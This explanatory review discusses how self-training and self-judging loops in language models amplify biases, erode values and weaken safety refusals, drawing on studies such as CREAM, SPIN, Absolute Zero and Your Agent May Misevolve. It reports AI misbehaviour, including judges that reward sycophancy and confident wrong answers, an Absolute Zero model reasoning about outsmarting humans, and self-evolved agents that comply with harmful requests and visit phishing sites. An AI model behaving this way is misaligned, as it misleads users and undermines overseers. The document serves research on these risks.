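Some of this growth would occur even with an impartial judge. Suppose the quality of the translation never changes, and the judge's score for each version is off by a random amount, typically 5 points. If a revision is kept only when it scores higher, the surviving version is the one whose score has the largest upward error so far. After ten revisions it would be overrated by about 8 points on average, which is roughly what GPT-4 and Gemini gained. This is the winner's curse again, so a rise of this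 size doesn't show that the judge itself became more biased.

Xu and colleagues found a related effect when they imitated the selection step of a self-rewarding loop, still without training. They had a model write between 1 and 32 candidate translations and pick the one it scored highest. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single candidate by 8.8 points, its pick from four by 14.1, its pick from eight by 19.8 and its pick from 32 by 20.9. The increase may have levelled off because a judge can't award more than a perfect score.

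A consistent preference matters more for value drift than random errors do, and another of their tests suggests that the models have one. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rewrite a translation program's output in their own words. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low, but after the rewriting, all three models' scores rose relative to the actual quality, mostly because the models mistook a loss of quality for an improvement.

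The self-bias of LLaMA2-70B stopped growing after about five steps, while that of the smaller 7B and 13B versions kept rising. Criticism from a program with access to the correct translation reduced self-bias and improved the translations, so the models could evidently correct their errors when an outside source identified them.

### Labels more certain than the judge

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied how such mistakes affect several rounds of training. When two answers are about equally good, a judge that has to pick one does so more or less at random. DPO then treats the choice as certain and widens the gap between the answers. The next model starts with that accidental preference and uses it to label new data. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that bias accumulates in this way and causes the decline they saw in models of about 7 billion parameters.

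The experimenters scored an answer by how much more probable it had become under the current model than under the original, which is the gain g(y) from the DPO loss. An answer therefore gets a high reward when earlier training has already favoured it. They used this score instead of a prompted judge because small models judged so badly from written instructions that performance fell in the first self-judged round.

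Their remedy compares the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous model's. Five answers make ten pairs, and the consistency rate C is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Training then uses each pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

Here the first answer in each bracket is the one that DPO makes more likely. If C is 0.9, the loss is lowest when the model favours the labelled winner with a probability of 90 per cent, and it rises if that probability goes higher. If C is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model has no preference. Under plain DPO, the loss keeps falling as the model favours the labelled winner more strongly.

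The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy, in per cent, on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic.

| Self-judged rounds | Plain self-rewarding | With the consistency remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

After only one round, plain self-rewarding would have looked like a modest success. With the weaker Llama-2, two plain rounds lowered accuracy from 49 to 40 per cent. The remedy, which uses the model's own judgement more cautiously, raised it to 51 per cent, and a separately trained reward model, with help from the correct answers, raised it to 59. For a weak model, then, a better judge helped far more than the remedy did.

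The plain loop's decline looks more like accumulated noise than a growing bias. After two self-judged rounds, successive Llama-3 judges ranked only 46 per cent of pairs in the same order, slightly fewer than expected from unrelated rankings. Judges with a stable bias toward long or flattering answers should have agreed much more often. With the remedy, agreement reached 92 per cent.

High agreement is ambiguous, because two successive judges will also agree if they share a bias, and the method would do almost nothing to correct it. The method is also less targeted than its rationale implies, because Wang and colleagues average C over all the prompts. In a given round, it therefore softens every label by the same amount, whether the two judges dispute the label or agree on it completely. It still outperformed a version with a hand-picked constant, which scored 81.3 per cent after two rounds.

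### Forecasting where a value ends up

Neither self-rewarding experiment measured values. A project that one researcher posted on a forum in 2026 did measure them, but it lasted only five weeks and used small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher fine-tuned the models to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code, then ran them through short self-training loops.

In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two that did best. SFT on those two produced the next model, and the value was then measured again on a separate set of prompts. For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it came from the model's answers to three fixed questions about its own coding habits, which the original model scored from 0 to 1. The judge and the sources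 of the candidates and alternatives varied between runs, so not all of them were pure self-judgement.

The researcher borrowed the selection equations of population genetics and measured two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product estimates how far the kept answers differ from the whole set:

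$$\text{shift} \approx \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

The formula needs no further constant because of the two-out-of-six rule. When scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six lie on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge that chose answers only by the value would shift it by roughly one standard deviation. Across 367 rounds, the product explained 80 per cent of the variation in the actual shifts.

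Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then moved the model approximately to the average of the kept answers. Predicting that the next measured value would equal this average gave a typical error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The improvement is moderate because the measurements came from limited samples.

The forecasts for whole runs were more impressive. Using only spread, agreement and the make-up of the candidates in the first round, the researcher predicted final values with an average error of 0.118, against 0.431 for assuming no change. But assuming no change is an easy forecast to beat when a judge is selecting a third of the candidates. The 0.431 is more informative as a measure of drift. Values moved by that much on average, which is a very large change on a scale from 0 to 1 for so few rounds.

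Most of the drift happened early. The average distance from the starting value was 0.31 after one round of the forecast and 0.43 after four. The formula suggests why. Suppose the model gives a risky answer to every prompt half the time, so the spread is 0.5, and suppose the judge's agreement is 0.4. The first round raises the share of risky answers by 20 points, to 70 per cent. The spread then falls to 0.46, so the second round adds 18 points, and the third takes the share to nearly 100 per cent. After that, the candidate answers no longer differ, so the judge has nothing to choose between.

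A value can also get stuck in the middle of its range. If a model always gambles on half the prompts and never on the others, it gambles 50 per cent of the time on average, but the spread within each prompt is zero, so no judge can change that average. One run in the project had stalled because its candidate answers had become too alike. When the researcher added answers from the original model, the spread recovered and the judge began to move the value again. In another run the value had risen almost to its maximum, and a judge that always chose the least risky answer brought it back down. These are single experiments, but they fit the formula.

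The forecast is weakest on agreement, which changed as training altered the candidates. In one group of runs that differed only in their random numbers, those changes caused some runs to rise and others to fall. After the researcher added random variation to the model, the simulated runs scattered about as widely as the real ones, and ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of final values contained 89 per cent. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate the risk of drift, but not to predict reliably which way a balanced loop will move.

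### Which biases grow, and under which judge

Small biases in a judge can grow over rounds of training, but answer length is the only trait here that clearly kept growing while a model judged its own answers. Even for length, nobody measured how strongly the first judge favoured longer answers or ran the training loop with a judge that ignored length.

Self-judgement may not be essential either, since answers also lengthened when Ren and colleagues had another model pick the most helpful ones. The judge's preference for long or short answers probably matters more than whether it wrote them. Judges' preferences on length have changed since 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five separately trained reward models. The oldest favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, penalised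 wordiness and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A training loop that used one of these as its judge would presumably make answers shorter.

The judge's stylistic bias is better documented than its effect on training. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate weekly with how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in some cases. They did not run a training loop. By the formula above, keeping two of every six candidates with an agreement of 0.1 would shift a style by a tenth of a standard deviation per round, and by a full standard deviation in ten rounds if neither the spread nor the agreement changed. A bias that explains 1 per cent of the variation in rewards could therefore become conspicuous, but no experiment described here followed one that far.

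Risk preference shifted a lot, but the experimenter had planted that preference in the judge, and it was not a small bias. The direction of the shift depended on the judge, and the shift levelled off as the candidate answers became more alike. In *CREAM*, the plain loop got worse faster with each round and showed no sign of levelling off by the fifth round.

Two other biases seem more worrying for values than length bias. All five reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer expressed with uncertainty, so they would tend to select against answers that admit doubt. They also favoured agreement with users. On questions where a reward model otherwise ranked the correct answer highest, it endorsed a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

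Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A model that judges its own answers may not have these biases to the same degree, but if it does, sycophancy will be harder to remove than wordiness.

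### Better scores and changed values

A higher win rate shows that a judge prefers the new answers, but not whether the model has become better at pursuing the same goals or has begun to favour something else. Both may have happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the model's judgements came closer to people's while its answers more than doubled in length. If GPT-4 also favours long answers, its verdicts can't separate the two. Comparing only answers of similar length would help, as would testing whether the later model still gives a short answer when that is best.

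The accuracy scores in *CREAM* do not measure what the model favours. The fall from 81 to 69 per cent shows that the model became worse at science questions and arithmetic, but its preferences may not have changed. Accuracy stayed stable under the consistency remedy, but the model could still have become steadily more flattering, since none of the five tests would detect that. Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as work they had yet to do.

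Measuring a model's values directly requires questions that a better model would not necessarily answer differently. *Value Drifts* (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models open questions about contested subjects such as immigration at several points in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A language model then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Repeating the questions during training shows how far a stance moves and when. Running the same test between rounds of a self-rewarding loop would show whether the model's opinions shift while its win rate climbs.

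In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels traced the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A developer who looked only at the finished model would have missed the reversal. The researchers also predicted the changes during DPO before that stage began, by comparing the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected answers. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. In a self-judging loop, a developer could run such a check on each new set of answer pairs and reject sets likely to cause unwanted changes before training the next model.

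## Whether bias grows by the same process as loss of diversity

Developers can slow model collapse, for example by keeping human text in the training data. If value drift comes from the same process, the same remedies should limit it, and a loss of variety would be a warning sign.

Suppose a model writes 100 film reviews, 50 of them favourable. After ten rounds of retraining, its successor might write 90 favourable reviews, with wording as varied as before. Its verdicts would have drifted, but it would not have lost variety in its wording. Alternatively, the successor might still write 50 reviews of each kind, but repeat one favourable review and one unfavourable review with small changes. It would then have lost variety without drifting. The bluntness example with cautious sampling came close to this second case, since most of the variation disappeared while the mean hardly moved.

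Experimenters need separate measures for diversity and bias. To measure diversity, they can count the different words in the texts, or convert the texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculate the distances between them. Measuring bias requires classifying the verdicts in the texts and counting how many there are of each kind.

Growing bias overlaps with loss of diversity because it can make a model's verdicts more uniform. Half of the original model's reviews are favourable, so two picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time. Once 90 per cent are favourable, two disagree only 18 per cent of the time. Drift from an even split towards either extreme therefore makes verdicts more uniform. But a bad habit that starts out rare can spread while the model's answers become more varied. If flattery spreads from 10 to 50 per cent of answers, the chance that two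 answers differ in this respect rises from 18 to 50 per cent.

### A political lean in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, argue that bias grows by a different process from loss of diversity. They retrained OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 1,518 US political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The retrained model then continued these articles in 64-token blocks, as in the Wikipedia experiment on model collapse. Its continuations became the next training set, and the loop ran for ten rounds. A classifier labelled each generated article left, centre or right, and another program scored each sentence from 0 (noise) to 3 (clear prose).

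Before any retraining, 47 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 48 per cent were centrist, so about 5 per cent leaned left. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 54 per cent, and training on generated text raised it to 68 per cent by the sixth round, where it levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 per cent, so left-leaning articles must have almost vanished. They were the rarest kind to begin with, and model collapse predicts the loss of the rarest outputs.

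The sentence scores fell over the same rounds, and by the tenth the text was largely incoherent. This makes the later political labels doubtful, because the classifier was trained on human journalism. Wang and colleagues also read one chain closely, which began with an NBC News article critical of Donald Trump's immigration policy. By the fourth generation, the text praised him as "a man of action".

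Their theoretical argument splits the model's weights θ into an unbiased part and a biased part b. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss L, so a step enlarges the biased part whenever

$$b \cdot \nabla L(\theta) < 0$$

This condition doesn't require sampling error, which can cause model collapse by itself. But the condition mostly restates that the bias grows. It doesn't predict which training data will make this product negative, and it assumes that someone can separate the biased part of a network's weights from the rest.

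A simulation by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that bias can grow without much sampling error. They drew 100,000 samples, enough to leave hardly any sampling error, from a symmetrical curve between 0 and 1. They then fitted a new curve, giving more weight to samples that an earlier, biased model considered probable, and repeated this with each new model's samples and weights. The mean moved from 0.5 towards 0.6. Without the weighting, the curve stayed where it was.

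However, the weighted curve also became narrower in every round. If the weight is the height of the previous curve, the mean is 0.57 after the first fit and 0.58 after the second, while the standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.17 and then 0.14. Ten rounds later the mean is almost 0.6 and the standard deviation is below 0.01. The simulation separates bias from sampling error but not from loss of variety, because the same weighting rule causes both the bias and the loss of variety.

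### Three remedies and two sets of neurons

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for collapse. In the first, they overfitted each model by making five times as many passes through the data. In the second (preservation), they put a random 10 per cent of the real articles back into every round. In the third (accumulation), they added each new training set to all the earlier ones.

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the bias kept growing even when collapse was mitigated, but the detailed results are more mixed. In the 2024 version, overfitting slowed the rightward shift in early rounds but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. Preservation and accumulation worked well against both bias and collapse, and reduced the lean. In a later version, Wang and colleagues report that preservation failed to stop the bias only when the starting articles were centrist instead of balanced.

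This is weaker evidence for separate processes than the abstract suggests, because one remedy dealt with both problems when the human articles were balanced. It is better evidence that adding 10 per cent human text can restore coherence without correcting bias, depending on which articles are included.

The researchers also correlated the weight of each of the network's 9,216 neurons with the share of right-leaning articles, and separately with text quality, across 66 versions of the model. In the 2024 analysis, the weights of 553 neurons correlated with the share of right-leaning articles, while only one correlated with text quality. When the researchers used the neurons' activity instead, the counts were 3,062 and two.

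Collapse may happen through many small changes, none of which passes a strict statistical threshold, so finding almost no neurons that track quality doesn't show that collapse happens elsewhere in the network. The correlations also don't establish what causes the lean, because many weights change steadily with more training, whether or not they contribute to it. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter the 553 neurons and see whether the lean changed.

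*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* describes experiments in which researchers disabled parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2. They found that the computations behind gender and demographic bias were often concentrated in a few layers. In the activity analysis, by contrast, a third of all neurons tracked political lean. Political bias may be more spread out, but I would guess that many of those neurons changed alongside it without causing it.

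GPT-2 is also a poor guide to which way current models would drift. It was not trained as an assistant, and Wang and colleagues cite studies that found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT and Gemini. A training loop that started from one of those models might drift in the opposite direction from GPT-2, or towards neutrality, as the chains of generated political tweets did.

### Gender gaps in generated biographies

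*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used a newer but still very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote the biographies used in five further rounds of training. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after reading three human examples. The researchers ran both versions as restarted and as continual loops, and trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

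To measure bias, they had the model read real biographies and choose between each person's profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the 28 differences into one figure that gives large differences extra weight. This figure was 13.2 points when the loops began. The model scored 42.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

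| Training data | Gap after 1 further round | After 2 | After 4 | After 5 | MMLU after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.6 | not run | 34.6% |
| Seeded, continual | 15.8 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 33.8% |
| Few-shot, continual | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 26.9% |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.3% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 39.4% |

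The control makes this experiment more informative than the one on GPT-2. After four further rounds, the human-text model and the seeded continual model had lost about the same amount of general knowledge, but the gap had widened only in the model that trained on generated text, so a general decline in ability can't explain the wider gap. The range of vocabulary in the seeded biographies also changed only modestly, while the gaps in some professions grew a great deal. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and 43 points less often after five rounds.

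Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four loops while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Their comparison with perplexity is less useful because they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and generated text is easy to predict. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded continual loop. In the GPT-2 experiment, it improved even as the articles became incoherent.

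The evidence that bias accumulates over rounds is weaker. In the seeded restarted loop, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. The researchers describe the continual loop as reinforcing existing associations between gender and profession. That description fits nurses and professors better than some other professions. The gap widened in 20 of the 28 professions, but for rappers, most of whom in the data are men, it shrank from 15 points to 5. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

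The few-shot continual loop shows how collapse can hide a bias. Its bias gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell almost to the starting level, while its MMLU score fell to 24.6 per cent, about chance level. A model can look fairer when it starts making mistakes about everyone instead of mainly about male nurses. Roe and colleagues saw a related interaction when traits that were growing stronger made answers incoherent.

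A gap in recognition is also different from a value. It shows that the model uses gender as a clue to profession, which may or may not affect the advice it gives or the people it favours.

### How faithfully a model copies its data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) had already proposed a mechanism that can produce both effects. Suppose a data set contains photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which women are which. A model that always gives the most probable label will label every new photograph "nurse". If those labels enter the next training set, the share of photographs labelled "nurse" rises. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will keep labelling two thirds of new photographs "nurse".

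Always choosing the most probable label removes variety and strengthens the majority in the same step. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's outputs stays within a small error δ of the bias in its training data. If each round adds m new human examples and k model-labelled ones to a growing data set, the total increase in bias, after any number of rounds, is at most

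$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If δ is one percentage point and the new examples are half human and half model, the bias can rise by at most two points. The limit is ten points if nine tenths of the new examples come from the model, and there is no limit if none come from humans.

Their experiments broadly agreed with this. In text generation, toxicity and repetition both increased, and random sampling was much more stable than beam search. Overfitting helped beam search because an overfitted model reproduces the proportions in its training data more closely. Repetition grew by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.3, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599.

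This theory also explains why protection works in only one direction. A model that reproduces the whole distribution of its training data preserves both the variety and the average verdict. But a model can match the data's variety of vocabulary and still get the proportion of favourable reviews wrong. The bound also applies only to the outputs that the loop measures. For example, it would limit growth in the share of male professors in generated biographies, but not a change in how the model judges biographies written by people.

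### Why self-training helps in some experiments and harms in others

The variety of a model's outputs is an unreliable guide even to its ability. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that experiments reporting improvement usually combined strong models with carefully designed prompts and filters, while those reporting collapse used small models and simple generation. To separate these factors, they ran a simple loop on stronger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and was then trained further on them.

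Average scores on six tests never improved. When the models wrote without human opening text, the smaller one's average fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. Filtering the text by perplexity didn't raise the average above its starting level. The embedding-based measure of variety had no consistent relation to the scores, whereas GPT-4o's preference for the original human text over the generated text grew with every round.

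Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on knowledge that people build into the prompts and filters. That is plausible, but they didn't run a carefully designed loop for comparison, and they tested only ability. If they are right, the benefit should be limited to what the designers had in mind.

### Remedies that may leave values unprotected

On this evidence, bias and loss of diversity can have the same cause, such as a training loop that always selects the most probable output, but neither reliably indicates the other. A remedy that restores diversity will protect a value only if it also acts on whatever is making that value drift.

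Random sampling removes the push towards the majority that Taori and Hashimoto described. It doesn't counteract a biased judge or remove other causes of bias. The gender gap widened even though Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a setting that kept vocabulary close to the human level. Overfitting seems a bad choice because it damaged the text and only delayed the political shift in GPT-2.

Human text is more promising, but its content matters more than its amount. In the seeded biographies, nearly half the text in each training set was human, and the gap still grew. The human-written openings may have kept the style and subject realistic without correcting the model's bias about who becomes a nurse. Accumulating old data has a similar weakness, because every set after the first may contain some of the bias the developer wants to remove.

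Filtering for predictable text could worsen bias because it favours whatever attitude a model's stock phrases express, as does a judge that rewards probable answers. In the film example, a developer could restore varied wording by adding 1,000 human reviews, but if 900 of them were favourable, the successor would learn to praise nine films in ten.

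## Safety behaviour after self-play and training on self-set tasks

Unlike imitation, self-play shows a model which of its answers worked, because each one is tested against an opponent or a problem the model set itself. When an outside rule decides the outcome, the standard of success stays the same however much the model changes. But that standard covers only what the rule tests. Applying the rules of Go or checking a computer program's output doesn't test whether a model flatters people or helps them make weapons.

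### A game with a fixed target

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go and other board games through self-play, with no human games to imitate. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the rules determine which strategies no opponent can beat, so they fix the target before training begins. If both copies of the program pick up the same weak opening, any variation that exploits it wins more games. Training then makes that variation more likely, and the weak opening stops working. A model that judges its own outputs has no such correction, because a bad habit in its outputs may also affect its judgments.

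A fixed target doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player trained only to beat its latest predecessor would cycle forever through rock, paper and scissors, and never settle on the unbeatable strategy of playing each a third of the time. The rules also don't constrain behaviour that doesn't affect the result. If two moves both win, a program could end up favouring either one, and which one it favours could drift without making it lose any games. A language model's caution might drift in the same way if the model trains only on puzzles.

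### Human answers as the target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, trained a language model against its own previous version. Their method, SPIN, uses a data set of prompts, each paired with an answer that they treat as human-written. In every round, the previous model answers the same prompts. The new model starts as a copy of the previous one and learns to tell the human answers from that model's answers. It then becomes the opponent in the next round.

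The training step closely resembles DPO. The human answer y is the chosen one, the predecessor's answer y′ is the rejected one, and the predecessor is also the reference model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\big], \qquad f(y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

Here p_θt is the predecessor, p_θ is the new model, and λ works like β in DPO. Suppose the predecessor gives every answer as often as people do. Then y and y′ come from the same distribution, and the difference f(y) − f(y′) averages zero whatever the new model does. Because ℓ curves upwards, any spread around zero raises the average loss. The loss is therefore lowest when f is zero everywhere, so the new model is identical to the predecessor. If the two distributions differ, training can lower the loss by raising f for answers that people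 give more often than the predecessor does. The human distribution is thus the only fixed point for a model flexible enough to match the data.

In the flattery example, suppose 10 per cent of human answers flatter the user and 30 per cent of the model's do. The human answer is frank and the model's is flattering in 27 per cent of pairs, while the reverse is true in only 7 per cent, so training mostly discourages flattery. Once the model also flatters 10 per cent of the time, each kind of pair makes up 9 per cent, and their effects cancel out. If the developers' earlier work had already reduced the model's rate to 2 per cent, pairs that encourage flattery would have outnumbered those that discourage it by more than five to one. SPIN would then have undone that work, as would retraining on a mixture that includes human data.

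Like the experiments in which Roe and colleagues saw planted traits grow, SPIN uses preference training in a continual loop, with each round further training the previous round's weights. Their loop always preferred the newest model's answers and kept changing the model, whereas SPIN always rejects the newest model's answers and stops changing it once they match the target. Continual preference training can therefore amplify a trait or keep it stable, depending on which answers the developers label as better.

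SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of general tests from 58.1 to 63.2, while further SFT on the same data set brought no gain or made the model worse. It is doubtful that people wrote the target answers. One of them, to a question about commuting in Southampton, begins "I don't have access to current data", which sounds much more like a chatbot than a person. If a model wrote them, the loop would still be stable, but it would converge on that model's habits, so its stability would not anchor it to human values.

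### A model that sets its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the data set as well. One model proposes and solves coding tasks, and a program that runs Python code checks the tasks and the solutions. People need to supply only one trivial example, a program that returns its input.

The model trains on three kinds of task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. For the first two, it proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output, which becomes part of the task. The model then attempts the task and Python checks the attempt. Reinforcement learning updates the weights for both proposing and solving before the next step, so each training step is in effect a small round of a continual loop.

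The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several trial attempts in which the current model solves the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ or } r = 1 \\ 1 - r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves four times earns a reward of 0.5, one it solves once earns 0.875, and one it never solves earns 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks the model can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Python determines which answers are right throughout training, but the mix of tasks can change because the model's own reward influences which ones come up.

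The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on coding tasks. If training on code can improve mathematics that much, it could plausibly affect other behaviour too, including behaviour that nobody was checking.

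Zhao and colleagues reported several cases of worrying reasoning from a version of their system based on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote while reasoning about a task that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that such systems still need oversight.

It is hard to tell what caused these passages. The paper doesn't report how often they occurred or whether the original Llama model wrote similar things when given the same tasks. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it did not directly encourage or discourage talk of outsmarting humans. The paper also gives test scores for a Llama-3.1-8B that another team had trained by reinforcement learning on tasks chosen by people. Counting such passages in that model's reasoning would have helped to show whether self-set tasks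 contributed to them.

The loop's safety check rejected programs that used certain software packages, to protect the computer running them. It did not address how the model would answer a harmful request.

### Safety scores before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested that separately. They compared four published Absolute Zero models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. They tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). They also tested the coding models on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after self-training.

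| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety declined in all 14 comparisons. Some of the declines were small, such as 18 more unsafe answers out of 400 for the 7B model on HarmBench, but the same model gave about 1,300 more unsafe answers on SALAD-Bench, too many to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The declines on the three general tests ranged from 2.7 to 11.6 points. The decline on RedCode-Gen was much larger, with the smaller coding model refusing 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

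These results are not all evidence of lost safety training. The starting models were base models, not yet trained as assistants, and already gave unsafe answers to a third of HarmBench requests. Some of their "safe" answers may have been too confused to help anyone, in which case a model that got better at completing tasks would score as less safe without becoming less inclined to refuse. This objection applies less to the RedCode-Gen result, which counts outright refusals. But RedCode-Gen's requests resemble the coding tasks in the training loop, where the model had learned to respond to every task, so they may show the effect at its strongest.

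To test whether the decline builds up over training, Shao and colleagues repeated the training of the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. A smoothed curve through the scores slopes downwards for both models, and they conclude that each step contributes to a gradual decline. A gradual decline fits the data better than a single sudden loss, but ordinary training on a fixed set of tasks might well produce the same slope.

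They also tested two systems built on models that had already been through further training. AgentGen, based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, learns from planning tasks in environments invented by a language model. It became less safe on a benchmark for agents. SEAgent learns to operate a computer from tasks that grow harder as it improves. In 140 risky situations, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. After self-training, it followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

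Greater ability could again explain part of the change. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary office and media tasks rose by about 18 to 28 points, and an agent that completes more tasks will also complete more harmful ones. However, a language model that judged the agent's intentions, whether or not the agent achieved them, also rated them less safe in most categories, which is harder to explain by greater ability.

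### A follow-up with models trained to refuse

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) provide a better test of whether trained refusals survive, because their models refused nearly all harmful requests at the start. They ran Absolute Zero and another method, EVOL-RL, on small assistant models from three families. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model refused before and after 500 steps of EVOL-RL.

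| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2 | 72.1 |

Absolute Zero had a similar effect. The models' refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, then declined more slowly. When the researchers continued training the Gemma model to 5,000 steps, refusals fell to 61.2 per cent. At the average pace of the first 500 steps, refusals would have reached zero by about step 2,100. The erosion evidently continued, but extrapolating from the early losses would have greatly overestimated it.

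The exact figures need some caution. The paper gives the same figure, 69.85 per cent, for Qwen3-4B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. No whole number of refusals out of 520 produces that percentage, although an average over several runs could. The paper also gives two different values for one of its main settings.

None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes closed models and large open ones, but its agents store experience in a memory and their weights don't change, so its results can't show how self-training affects weights.

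### Forgotten or pushed out

A program that checks code doesn't reward harmful answers over harmless ones, which leaves two explanations for the decline in safety. Training on coding tasks, which never call for refusal, may overwrite the model's habit of refusing. Or it may reward a general tendency to comply, which carries over to harmful requests.

Absolute Zero scores a wrong answer in the right format −0.5 and an answer in the wrong format −1, so it always penalises a refusal. But a model seldom refuses to predict the output of a short program, and if none of its attempts is a refusal, the reward has nothing to select against. In terms of the Price equation, the selection term for refusal is close to zero, so most of the loss of refusal behaviour must happen in transmission, as a side effect of changing the weights for other reasons. Forgetting therefore seems the more likely explanation,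 though these experiments don't establish it.

Testing habits unrelated to code or refusal, such as keeping to a requested tone, could distinguish general forgetting from a learned tendency to comply. Forgetting should weaken those habits too, while a tendency to comply should leave them unchanged or even strengthen them.

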